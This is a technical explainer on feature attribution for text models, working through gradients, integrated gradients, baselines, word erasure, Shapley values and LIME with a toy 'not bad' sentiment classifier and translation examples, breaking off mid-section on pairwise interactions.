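# Explaining single predictions in machine translation and sentiment analysis by crediting input words

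## What does it mean to credit a word for one prediction?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, which is that part's share of the credit or blame for the output. In a text model the parts are words or pieces of words, and the result is usually shown as a sentence with the high-scoring words coloured. The technique spread in natural language processing along with neural networks, which can have billions of parameters. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these networks with linear regression, where a few coefficients show which features matter, and with decision trees, whose rules a person can follow from top to bottom. Neural networks have no such readable coefficients or rules, so explaining their outputs requires a further calculation.

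How that calculation works depends on the kind of output. Sentiment analysis involves a single decision about whether to label a text, such as a film review, favourable or unfavourable. Machine translation turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another through a long series of decisions, each of which depends on the ones before.

### From text to a score

Before a model can process a text, a program cuts it into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, a paper on their software library for attribution in text generation, give the example of "Explanation", which may split into "Expl" and "anation". The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. (The usual version of BERT, the 2018 Google model on which much attribution research rests, has 768 numbers per token.) The layers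 of the network mix and transform these lists, and at the end comes a logit for each possible answer: a raw score, of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

With only two labels, a single logit $s$ is enough, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ gives the probability of the positive label. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of +2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05.

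A sentiment classifier goes through this once per text. A review of 20 tokens therefore gets 20 attribution scores, all for the same label.

A translation model goes through it once per output token. At step $t$ it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence $x$ and the target prefix $y_{<t}$, which is the part of the translation already written. One token joins the prefix and the model runs again. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

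$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Each output token is a separate prediction and needs its own scores, so the attribution is a matrix with one row per token. Each row is longer than the one before because every new token becomes an input to the later predictions.

Sarti and colleagues gave M2M-100, a multilingual translation model, the sentence "The teacher loses her job" and got the Dutch *De leraar verliest zijn baan*, in which "her" has become *zijn* ("his"). They computed their scores by multiplying gradients by the input embeddings. The last column shows the probability of each Dutch token.

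| Output token | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | | 0.69 |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | | 0.28 |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | | 0.35 |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | | 0.65 |
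| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

In the row for *zijn*, the English "teacher" scores only 0.03, while *leraar*, a male teacher, scores 0.13 and the verb just before the pronoun scores 0.18. These scores fit the guess that the masculine pronoun follows from a masculine noun already in the translation, though Sarti and colleagues offer such readings only as hypotheses. But "her" has the largest score in the row, 0.21, and the table does not show whether it pushed the model towards *zijn* or away from it, because the calculation behind the scores discards the sign.

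M2M-100 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder turns the whole source sentence into a set of representations, and its decoder uses those representations and the target prefix to produce the translation token by token. Because the source and prefix are separate inputs, an analyst can score either alone. A decoder-only model, the design of most current large language models, has a single stack of layers that processes the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far as one sequence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore scores every earlier token for each generated token, whether a person or the model wrote the earlier one.

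Prompted models of this general kind now compete with dedicated translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the field's yearly comparison of systems, places Gemini 2.5 Pro second and GPT-4.1 fourth for English to Swedish, based on automatic metrics alone. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for all 23 language directions that samples candidate translations from language models and then has language models compare them in pairs. For such a system, a token-by-token matrix covers only how one candidate was written, because choosing the winner is a separate prediction with its own inputs.

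The same models label sentiment when prompted to. The label is the next token, so the logit to explain is that of a word such as "positive".

### What the scores leave open

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a general definition. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to one number, and an attribution is a vector $\phi$ with a signed entry for each input feature. Most of the methods they survey aim at completeness, the property that

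$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

where $x'$ is the baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information, such as a sequence of all-zero embeddings. Methods get their numbers from different places: from gradients (how fast the output changes as an embedding changes), from the outputs that remain when words go missing, or from the attention weights inside the model. But even two people who use the same method can end up with different scores, because the definition leaves several decisions to them.

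Different methods can give the same word very different scores. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one film-review sentence and one BERT classifier. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the model judged films by the names in them would have found support or refutation depending on the method.

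Part of the discrepancy arises because some scores are signed and others are not. A signed score separates words that raise the output from words that lower it, so "dull" can score below zero in a positive review. An unsigned score measures only how strongly the output responds to a word, so it may rank "dull" first. The method that ranked "eastwood" first used unsigned scores.

Whether a token's score has a sign depends partly on how its gradient is reduced to one number. The gradient has one number for each dimension of the embedding, so several hundred numbers must be combined for each token. Suppose a token has three dimensions with gradients +3, −3 and 0.1. Their mean is only about 0.03 because the two large values cancel. The sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) is 6.1, and the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm) is about 4.2. A fourth option is to multiply each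 gradient by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products, which gives a score that can be positive or negative.

Bastings and colleagues measured the effect in practice. They enlarged SST2, a collection of short film-review sentences, by 20% with synthetic copies in which an invented token determines the label. BERT learned the rule. Its accuracy was close to 100% on test sentences where only the invented token predicts the label, while a model that had never seen the token got 50%. The most important token was therefore known, and a good method should rank it first. The L2 norm of the gradient did so in 99% of cases, the mean of the same gradients in 41 to 43%, and gradient times input in 29%. On an LSTM, an older type of network, gradient times input ranked the token first every time, so none of these methods can safely be assumed to work on another model without checking.

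Then there is the output itself. "The prediction" can mean a logit, a probability or the logarithm of a probability. For gradients, differentiating the softmax shows how the first two differ:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \left( \frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

The gradient of the probability depends on how a word affects the logit of the chosen answer $c$ relative to that of each rival $k$, while the gradient of the logit depends only on $c$. If the word "film" raises the logits for "positive" and "negative" equally, it gets a score when the target is the logit but none when the target is the probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) contains a theorem of the same form for image classifiers and warns that heat maps for a logit can highlight regions that support other classes.

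In a two-label classifier with a single logit $s$, the formula simplifies to $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$ times the gradient of $s$. Every token's gradient is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking should not change, and Bastings and colleagues found little difference for plain gradients and for gradient times input. They did find a difference for integrated gradients, which averages gradients at many points between the baseline and the input, because the factor varies across those points. With mask tokens as the baseline, the method ranked the invented token first in 71% of cases when it explained the logit and in 48% when it explained the probability.

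Taking the logarithm matters less for a single prediction, since the gradient of $\log P$ is the gradient of $P$ divided by $P$, which again scales the gradients for all tokens by the same factor. In preliminary tests on images, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) found nearly the same maps for $P$ and $\log P$, with few exceptions. Over a whole generated text, the logarithm is useful because it turns the product of step probabilities into a sum. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses that sum as its target, which reduces the matrix to one vector for the entire output and loses the detail of which word influenced which. Sarti and colleagues also allow a narrower target, the difference between two probabilities. For the Dutch pronoun, that would be the probability of *zijn* minus that of *haar* ("her"), and the scores would then bear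 on why the model produced one rather than the other.

Methods within a single study can credit words for different quantities. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) computes gradient scores for a logit but computes scores from erasing words for a probability, so comparing the scores partly means comparing a logit with a probability. When the word to explain consists of several tokens, the study uses only the first.

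Words that consist of several tokens raise a similar problem, since people want one score per word. If "Expl" scores 0.4 and "anation" scores −0.1, adding gives the word 0.3 and averaging gives it 0.15. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds token scores because sums preserve completeness. *DocXEval* (2026) also adds them, but then scales down the totals of larger groups so that size alone doesn't make them look important. The order of operations also matters, because taking norms before adding removes the signs that might have let scores cancel.

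The scores compare the input with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change them. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs at 1, so that the output is 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), changing only one input to 1 leaves the output at 0, and each input gets ½ of the credit. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first input has not changed, and the second gets all the credit. Both results are valid answers to different questions, which is why Sarpong and Commey want every study to report its baseline, its target and its way of grouping features.

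### Convincing and correct

However carefully someone makes these decisions, the scores explain only one prediction. Luo and colleagues call such explanations local and reserve "global" for an account of a model's whole logic. Bastings and colleagues mention a finding that, for BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, the rest of a review has little effect on the prediction when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". An attribution for one review may suggest this pattern by giving "3 out of 10" the highest score, but it takes many more reviews to establish it.

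*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Suppose a review praises the acting for three paragraphs and ends with "9 out of 10", and the classifier uses only the rating. A heat map that highlights "superb" and "moving" would be plausible to nearly everyone, since people would pick those words themselves, but it would be unfaithful because the classifier didn't use them.

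An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users trust the sensible-looking heat maps, distrust the odd ones, and make better decisions than they would without help, even though the highlights have nothing to do with why the model made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge might read such a map next to a prediction of reoffending and take it for the reasons behind the prediction. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites work in which unfaithful explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender.

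Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human approval should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, since any summary of a computation loses information, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness by model, task and type of input. That seems the right standard for word scores, which compress the computation a great deal. They trace the use of heat maps to the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse this assumption, and it can fail for an input of only two words.

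### Two words and one score

Take a toy sentiment classifier that knows only "not" and "bad". Let $a$ stand for the presence of "not" and $b$ for the presence of "bad". Each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and values in between stand for an embedding part of the way from the baseline to the word. The logit for the positive label is

$$s(a,b) = -a - 3b + 6ab$$

| Input | a | b | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
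|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| "bad" | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 | +2 | 0.88 |

Each word by itself lowers the score, but together they raise it because of the term $6ab$. This term belongs to neither word alone, since it vanishes if either is missing.

With the empty input as the baseline, completeness requires the two scores to sum to 2. This gives one equation for two unknowns, so it doesn't determine how much of the +2 belongs to each word. Adding "not" to "bad" raises the logit from −3 to +2, which suggests +5 for "not" and −3 for "bad". Starting from "not" and adding "bad" instead suggests −1 for "not" and +3 for "bad", which makes "bad" the favourable word. An even split also satisfies completeness, with +1 for each word.

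## How do gradients become word scores?

One way to divide the +2 between "not" and "bad" is to compare their gradients, the rates at which the logit changes with each embedding. Software computes the gradients for all tokens at once by running the model forwards and then applying the chain rule backwards through its layers. For the toy classifier, differentiation by hand gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a} = -1 + 6b, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial b} = -3 + 6a$$

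With both words present, the gradient is 5 for "not" and 3 for "bad", so slightly more of either word would raise the logit. With neither present, the gradients are −1 and −3. A word's gradient thus depends on the words around it, but it describes only how the logit changes very close to one input.

The simplest score is the norm of a token's gradient, which many papers call saliency. Each toy word has only one number, so the norms are the absolute values of the gradients, 5 and 3. Saliency does not give a word's share of the logit.

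Gradient times input is meant to compute such a share. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare it to the way people inspect a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up to the output. In the toy classifier they are 5 and 3, which add up to 8, although the logit is 2. The excess comes from the term $6ab$, which contributes its full 6 to each word's gradient, so the sum −1 − 3 + 6 + 6 counts the interaction twice.

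### Saturation

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that determined the output, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ its gradient is 0, so saliency and gradient times input both give $x$ no credit, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

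Confident classifiers are prone to saturation. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) describes how the output of a well-trained classifier levels off once its confidence is high. For example, the slope of the sigmoid function is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. This slope scales every word's gradient by the same factor, so it leaves the ranking of words unchanged. However, units inside the network can saturate for some words and not others, which does change the ranking.

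SmoothGrad, one of the methods that *GrAInS* (2025) compares, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. This makes the scores less erratic, but if all the copies fall in the same flat region, the average is still zero.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1, and let the input at each moment be $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, a point on the straight line between the two. The chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes along this line:

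$$\frac{df}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$, the total change in the output. Integrating the right side gives one term per token, and that term is the token's score:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

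Completeness follows directly, because the terms are the pieces of the total change.

In the toy classifier, the straight path from zero raises $a$ and $b$ together, so both equal $\alpha$. The gradient for "not" is $-1 + 6\alpha$, which averages 2, and the gradient for "bad" is $-3 + 6\alpha$, which averages 0. These averages are the words' scores, and they add up to the logit. "Bad" still affects the prediction, since deleting it would take the logit from +2 to −1. Its score is 0 because its gradient is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second, and the two halves cancel.

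A computer approximates the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points, or steps. For the toy classifier, the two scores then add up to $2 + 6/m$. A single step uses only the gradient at the input, so the total is 8, the same as for gradient times input. With 60 steps the total is 2.1, an error of 5%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, and they recommend checking the total and adding steps if the error is too large.

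They chose the method for its mathematical properties because they could think of no experiment that would separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the model or of the altered inputs. Two of these properties, or axioms, matter most:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Completeness guarantees this, since the feature must account for the whole difference.
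- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same scores, however their insides differ.

These axioms don't single out the straight path. Inserting "bad" first and "not" second is also a path from the baseline to the input, and it gives −3 to "bad" and +5 to "not", one of the splits that satisfied completeness before. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only one that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the function and have the same values. (Averaging over all orders of insertion gives what are known as Shapley values, which for this classifier are also 2 and 0.)

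DeepLIFT is a related method that uses differences instead of gradients. According to *Noiser* (2025), it compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and assigns credit based on the difference. In the saturated example above, the output rises by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1. But DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that, for positive inputs, both compute $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ and return 0 when this is negative. One subtracts the 1 before a ReLU and the other after it. For the input (3, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives scores of 2 and −1 in one network and 1.5 and −0.5 in the other, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT with this rule converges to integrated gradients as the steps become small.

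GradientSHAP computes gradients at random points between the input and baselines drawn from a distribution. With the zero baseline alone, a draw at $\alpha = 0.9$ would give "not" 4.4 and "bad" 2.4, and their averages over many draws would approach 2 and 0. The method can therefore be seen as a random approximation to integrated gradients that allows several baselines.

### Translation

In an early application to translation, also in the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues explained how an LSTM-based system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as *Guten Morgen Damen und Herren*. For each German token, they divided its output probability among the English tokens. Their baseline set all embeddings to zero except those of the start- and end-of-sentence markers. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. At 300 steps per output token, a 20-token translation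 would take 6,000 gradient calculations.

Most of the credit for *und* went to "and", and most of the credit for *Morgen* went to "morning". Sundararajan and colleagues remark that the results make intuitive sense, which is evidence of plausibility, but a sentence with such an obvious word-for-word translation is an easy case. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) applied integrated gradients, saliency, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP to two newer Transformer models, Marian-MT and mBART.

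### The baseline for a missing word

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which is a valid input and looks empty to a person, but text has no equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a sequence of zero vectors is not a valid text, but they defend it as a baseline, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word. However, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern in a question-answering example and suggests that the zero baseline was the main cause.

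*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible baselines for a classifier like RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT: zeros, the padding token that fills up short texts, the mask token, and the mean of all the embeddings. The choice can change how a word seems to count. Suppose the baseline vectors in the toy classifier lay halfway to each word, at $a = b = 0.5$, where the logit is −0.5. Integrated gradients would then give 1.75 to "not" and 0.75 to "bad", so "bad" would change from neutral to favourable.

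The model's output at the baseline also affects the word scores. If a classifier gives the baseline a 0.90 probability of being positive and a glowing review 0.95, the scores for the review's words sum to only 0.05. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero.

Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* for using the mask token as the baseline. BERT is trained to predict random words hidden behind this token, so the mask's embedding should be about equally close to every word. The padding token isn't trained this way, and its embedding may lie close to a word with a definite meaning.

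Whether a mask token works as a baseline depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a language model that learned to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the mask came to mean "no information here". Models that write from left to right, such as GPT-2, have no token trained to represent missing information, so Enguehard uses padding instead.

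### Points between words

Integrated gradients has another problem with text. An image halfway to black is still an image, but a vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "good" is generally not any word's embedding. The model never saw such vectors in training, so we may learn little from its gradients there about how it processes language.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays near real words. The algorithm starts at the word to be scored and picks an anchor word from that word's nearest neighbours. If a number in the anchor's embedding doesn't lie between the corresponding numbers for the current word and the baseline, the algorithm replaces it with a value one small step closer to the baseline. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from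 the anchor.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), and three sets of film reviews, SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. One measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the predicted label's probability falls after removing the top-scored words, here the top 20%. For DistilBERT on SST2, it improved from 0.248 with the straight path to 0.310 with the new one. Sanyal and Ren are too generous in counting eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset as wins on all measures. For BERT on SST2, for example, GradientSHAP did better on sufficiency, scoring 0.333 against the new method's 0.374. Sufficiency is the fall in probability when only the top-scored words remain, so lower is better.

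Their control experiment also casts doubt on how much the neighbouring words matter. They picked anchors at random from the vocabulary and measured how much the log-probability of DistilBERT's prediction fell when padding replaced the top-scored words. On IMDB it fell by 0.446 with the straight path, 0.834 with random anchors and 0.878 with the best version of the method, so random anchors produced about nine tenths of the improvement over the straight path.

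Enguehard then repeated the comparison with both baselines. The table gives comprehensiveness for DistilBERT, where higher is better.

| Method | SST2, padding | SST2, mask | IMDB, padding | IMDB, mask | Rotten Tomatoes, padding | Rotten Tomatoes, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.208 | 0.341 |
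| Discretized integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.273 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.378 | 0.331 |

The large gains for integrated gradients come from the change of baseline, since the results for gradient times input, which uses no baseline, barely change. Across three models, three datasets and three measures, the discretized path beats the straight one in 25 of 27 comparisons with padding as the baseline, but loses 26 of 27 with the mask as the baseline. For these classifiers, a good baseline helped more than a path close to real words.

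Enguehard raises a different objection. When all the words move away from the baseline together, the points in between form sentences whose meaning may be nothing like the original. Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients (last row), therefore moves each word in turn along the straight line from the mask to its real embedding, while keeping all the other words fixed. With the mask baseline, it beats ordinary integrated gradients in 23 of the 27 comparisons.

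The price is that the scores no longer add up to the output. Completeness now holds for each word separately: before normalisation, a word's score equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. For the toy classifier with a zero baseline, "not" gets 2 − (−3) = 5 and "bad" gets 2 − (−1) = 3, the same as with gradient times input. (The two methods agree here because the toy logit is linear in each word while the other stays fixed.)

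This also means that gradients are unnecessary if one only wants a score per word. A sentence of 25 words at 50 steps takes 1,250 gradient calculations. Masking each word in turn gives the same ranking, apart from approximation error, and takes 25 runs of the model plus one for the full sentence. The gradient method is slow on long texts, and Enguehard needed around five days on one graphics processor to score 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT. The equivalence also offers another explanation for the good test results, since comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing words and so favours a method that calculates nearly the same thing.

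### Later variants

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, returned to paths near real words but chose the points differently. They tested the method on the same three review datasets and on question answering. Most other recent variants come from research on images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents its method primarily for images but also includes text. The method breaks the difference between input and baseline into components and adds the largest ones first. On SST2 with BERT, its best faithfulness score was 0.2671, against 0.2676 for ordinary integrated gradients.

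Salek and Enguehard bend the path around regions with steep gradients. They also require the absolute values of the scores to sum to the absolute change in output, which rules out large positive and negative scores that offset each other. In the toy classifier, +5 and −3 fail this requirement, while 2 and 0 pass. The requirement does not rule out the cancellation behind the 0 for "bad", because that cancellation happens along the path within a single word. They tested the method on synthetic data and images.

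*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over many baselines drawn from the path, so the scores depend less on one starting point. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) change how each small rise or fall in the output is divided among the features. They spread the credit almost evenly unless some squared gradients stand out. On image models, this made the scores far more stable under tiny changes to the input, but the average lead was only 0.44% on tests that depend only on the ranking of features. The method would therefore offer little to someone who only wants to know which words matter most.

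The evidence on integrated gradients for large language models conflicts. *GrAInS*, which uses attributions to steer a model's output, found it the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that, with a zero baseline, it took much more computation than gradients at the input alone and gave worse scores, because much of the path ran through regions unlike anything in the model's training. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds that every score is zero if the whole path lies in a flat region. Completeness requires this because the output is the same at both ends of the path, so the remedy is a different baseline.

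## What can be learned by removing words?

A more direct way to find out whether a word matters is to remove it and run the model again. This doesn't require gradients or any other access to the model's internals, so it also works on a commercial system that returns only outputs.

The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time and scores the word by the change in the output. For "not bad" in the toy classifier, this gives 5 to "not" and 3 to "bad", the same scores as sequential integrated gradients.

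Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to three networks that read a sentence word by word: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads in both directions. The data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive. Let $L$ be the model's loss, $-\log P$ of the correct label, and let $L_{\setminus w}$ be the loss without the word $w$. The score is the relative change:

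$$I(w) = \frac{L_{\setminus w} - L}{L}$$

(The paper reverses the two terms in the numerator, but its published scores match the order used here.) Averaged over the test sentences that contain it, "masterpiece" scored 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, 32 in the LSTM and 3.3 in the plain network. Li and colleagues conclude that LSTMs focus better on sentiment words. However, dividing by $L$ inflates the scores of confident models. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a score of 9.5, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.41 gives 0.29. Some of the gap between the networks may therefore come from differences in confidence.

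Because the score uses the correct label, a negative value marks a word that misled the model. The sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" is positive, and removing "skip" cut the bidirectional LSTM's loss by 83%. Words of praise also misled the model in sentences like "i should be enjoying this".

Leave-one-out can miss words that duplicate each other. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either alone makes the model nearly certain, removing one changes little, so both score close to zero. A second method from the same paper removes several words together and looks for the smallest set whose removal changes the label. Trying every combination would take too long, so Li and colleagues trained another network by trial and error to decide which words to drop. The network received a reward of $1/|D|$ if dropping $|D|$ words changed the label, and nothing otherwise.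 They tested it on TripAdvisor hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. The search had to drop more words when the classifier was a bidirectional LSTM than when it was a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences. With the LSTM, it also sometimes dropped passages about the wrong aspect. The smallest set may not be unique. In the toy classifier, for example, removing either word turns "not bad" negative.

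### Averaging over word orders

Leave-one-out measures a word's effect only when all the other words are present. The Shapley value averages the effect over every combination of other words. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among the players, and SHAP is the best-known method that applies it to the inputs of a model. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the formula for one of $n$ players, which for a word $i$ in a text $N$ reads

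$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \; \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \\ |S| = k-1}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

The inner sum averages the word's effect over all sets of one size, and the outer sum averages over the sizes. The result is the same as adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each word contributes when it arrives. With two words there are two orders:

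| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 − 0 = −1 | 2 − (−1) = +3 | 2 |
| "bad", then "not" | 2 − (−3) = +5 | −3 − 0 = −3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Completeness holds because every order starts from the empty text and ends at the full one.

The drawback is the amount of computation. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, about a million for 20 words and over a billion for 30. In practice, programs sample a limited number of orders or subsets, which adds noise. For "not", a random order gives either −1 or +5, so the average over $m$ orders has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{m}$, which is still 0.3 after 100 orders. In a 200-word review, each order takes about 200 runs of the model.

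### Fitting a line to the outputs

LIME, from 2016, also removes many combinations of words but then fits a simple model to the results. As Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, describe it, the method combines a sparse linear fit with weights that favour texts close to the original. The steps are:

1. Remove random sets of words from the text to produce many altered copies.
2. Run the model on each copy.
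3. Give each copy a weight $\pi$, which is larger when fewer words are missing.
4. Fit a linear function to the outputs and use its coefficients as the word scores.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing. The fit then minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The last term pushes small coefficients to zero, so that the explanation names only a few words.

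For the toy classifier, suppose all four subsets have equal weight and $\lambda$ is 0. The best line is then $-1.5 + 2a + 0b$. Its slopes equal the Shapley values, but it fits poorly:

| Input | Logit | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | −1.5 |
| "not" | −1 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | −3 | −1.5 |
| "not bad" | 2 | 0.5 |

The line is off by 1.5 on every logit and gives the wrong sign for "not" alone. The scores also depend on the weights. If each missing word halves a copy's weight, the slopes become 3 and 1. As the weights concentrate further on copies close to the original, the slopes approach the leave-one-out scores, 5 and 3. The choice of weights therefore changes what a word's score measures.

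KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with the same kind of regression, but gives the most weight to copies that keep very few words or nearly all of them. If all copies have equal weight and the regression has no penalty, it gives Banzhaf values, another score from game theory, which counts every subset of the other words equally. Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same for two-word texts but can differ for longer ones.

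### Credit that belongs to a pair

The line fits badly because the toy classifier has an interaction, an effect of two words together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Four runs of the model are enough to measure it:

$$v(\text{not bad}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{bad}) + v(\text{neither}) = 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6$$

Shapley values add half of this 6 to each word's separate effect, which gives −1 + 3 = 2 for "not" and −3 + 3 = 0 for "bad". Leave-one-out counts the 6 twice, once for each word, as gradient times input does. You can't tell from either pair of scores that the words interact. A classifier with the logit $2a$, which doesn't depend on "bad", would have the same Shapley values.

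Kang and colleagues show the same problem in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, although masking "never" makes the sentence's score negative. Scoring pairs and larger groups of words would avoid this, but a 500-word review has 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three.

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, relies on the assumption that only a few groups matter. It writes the output as a sum of terms whose signs flip whenever a word in the group goes missing. With $u = +1$ for a word that is present and $u = -1$ for one that is missing, the toy classifier becomes

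$$s = -0.5 + 1 \cdot u_{\text{not}} + 0 \cdot u_{\text{bad}} + 1.5 \cdot u_{\text{not}} u_{\text{bad}}$$

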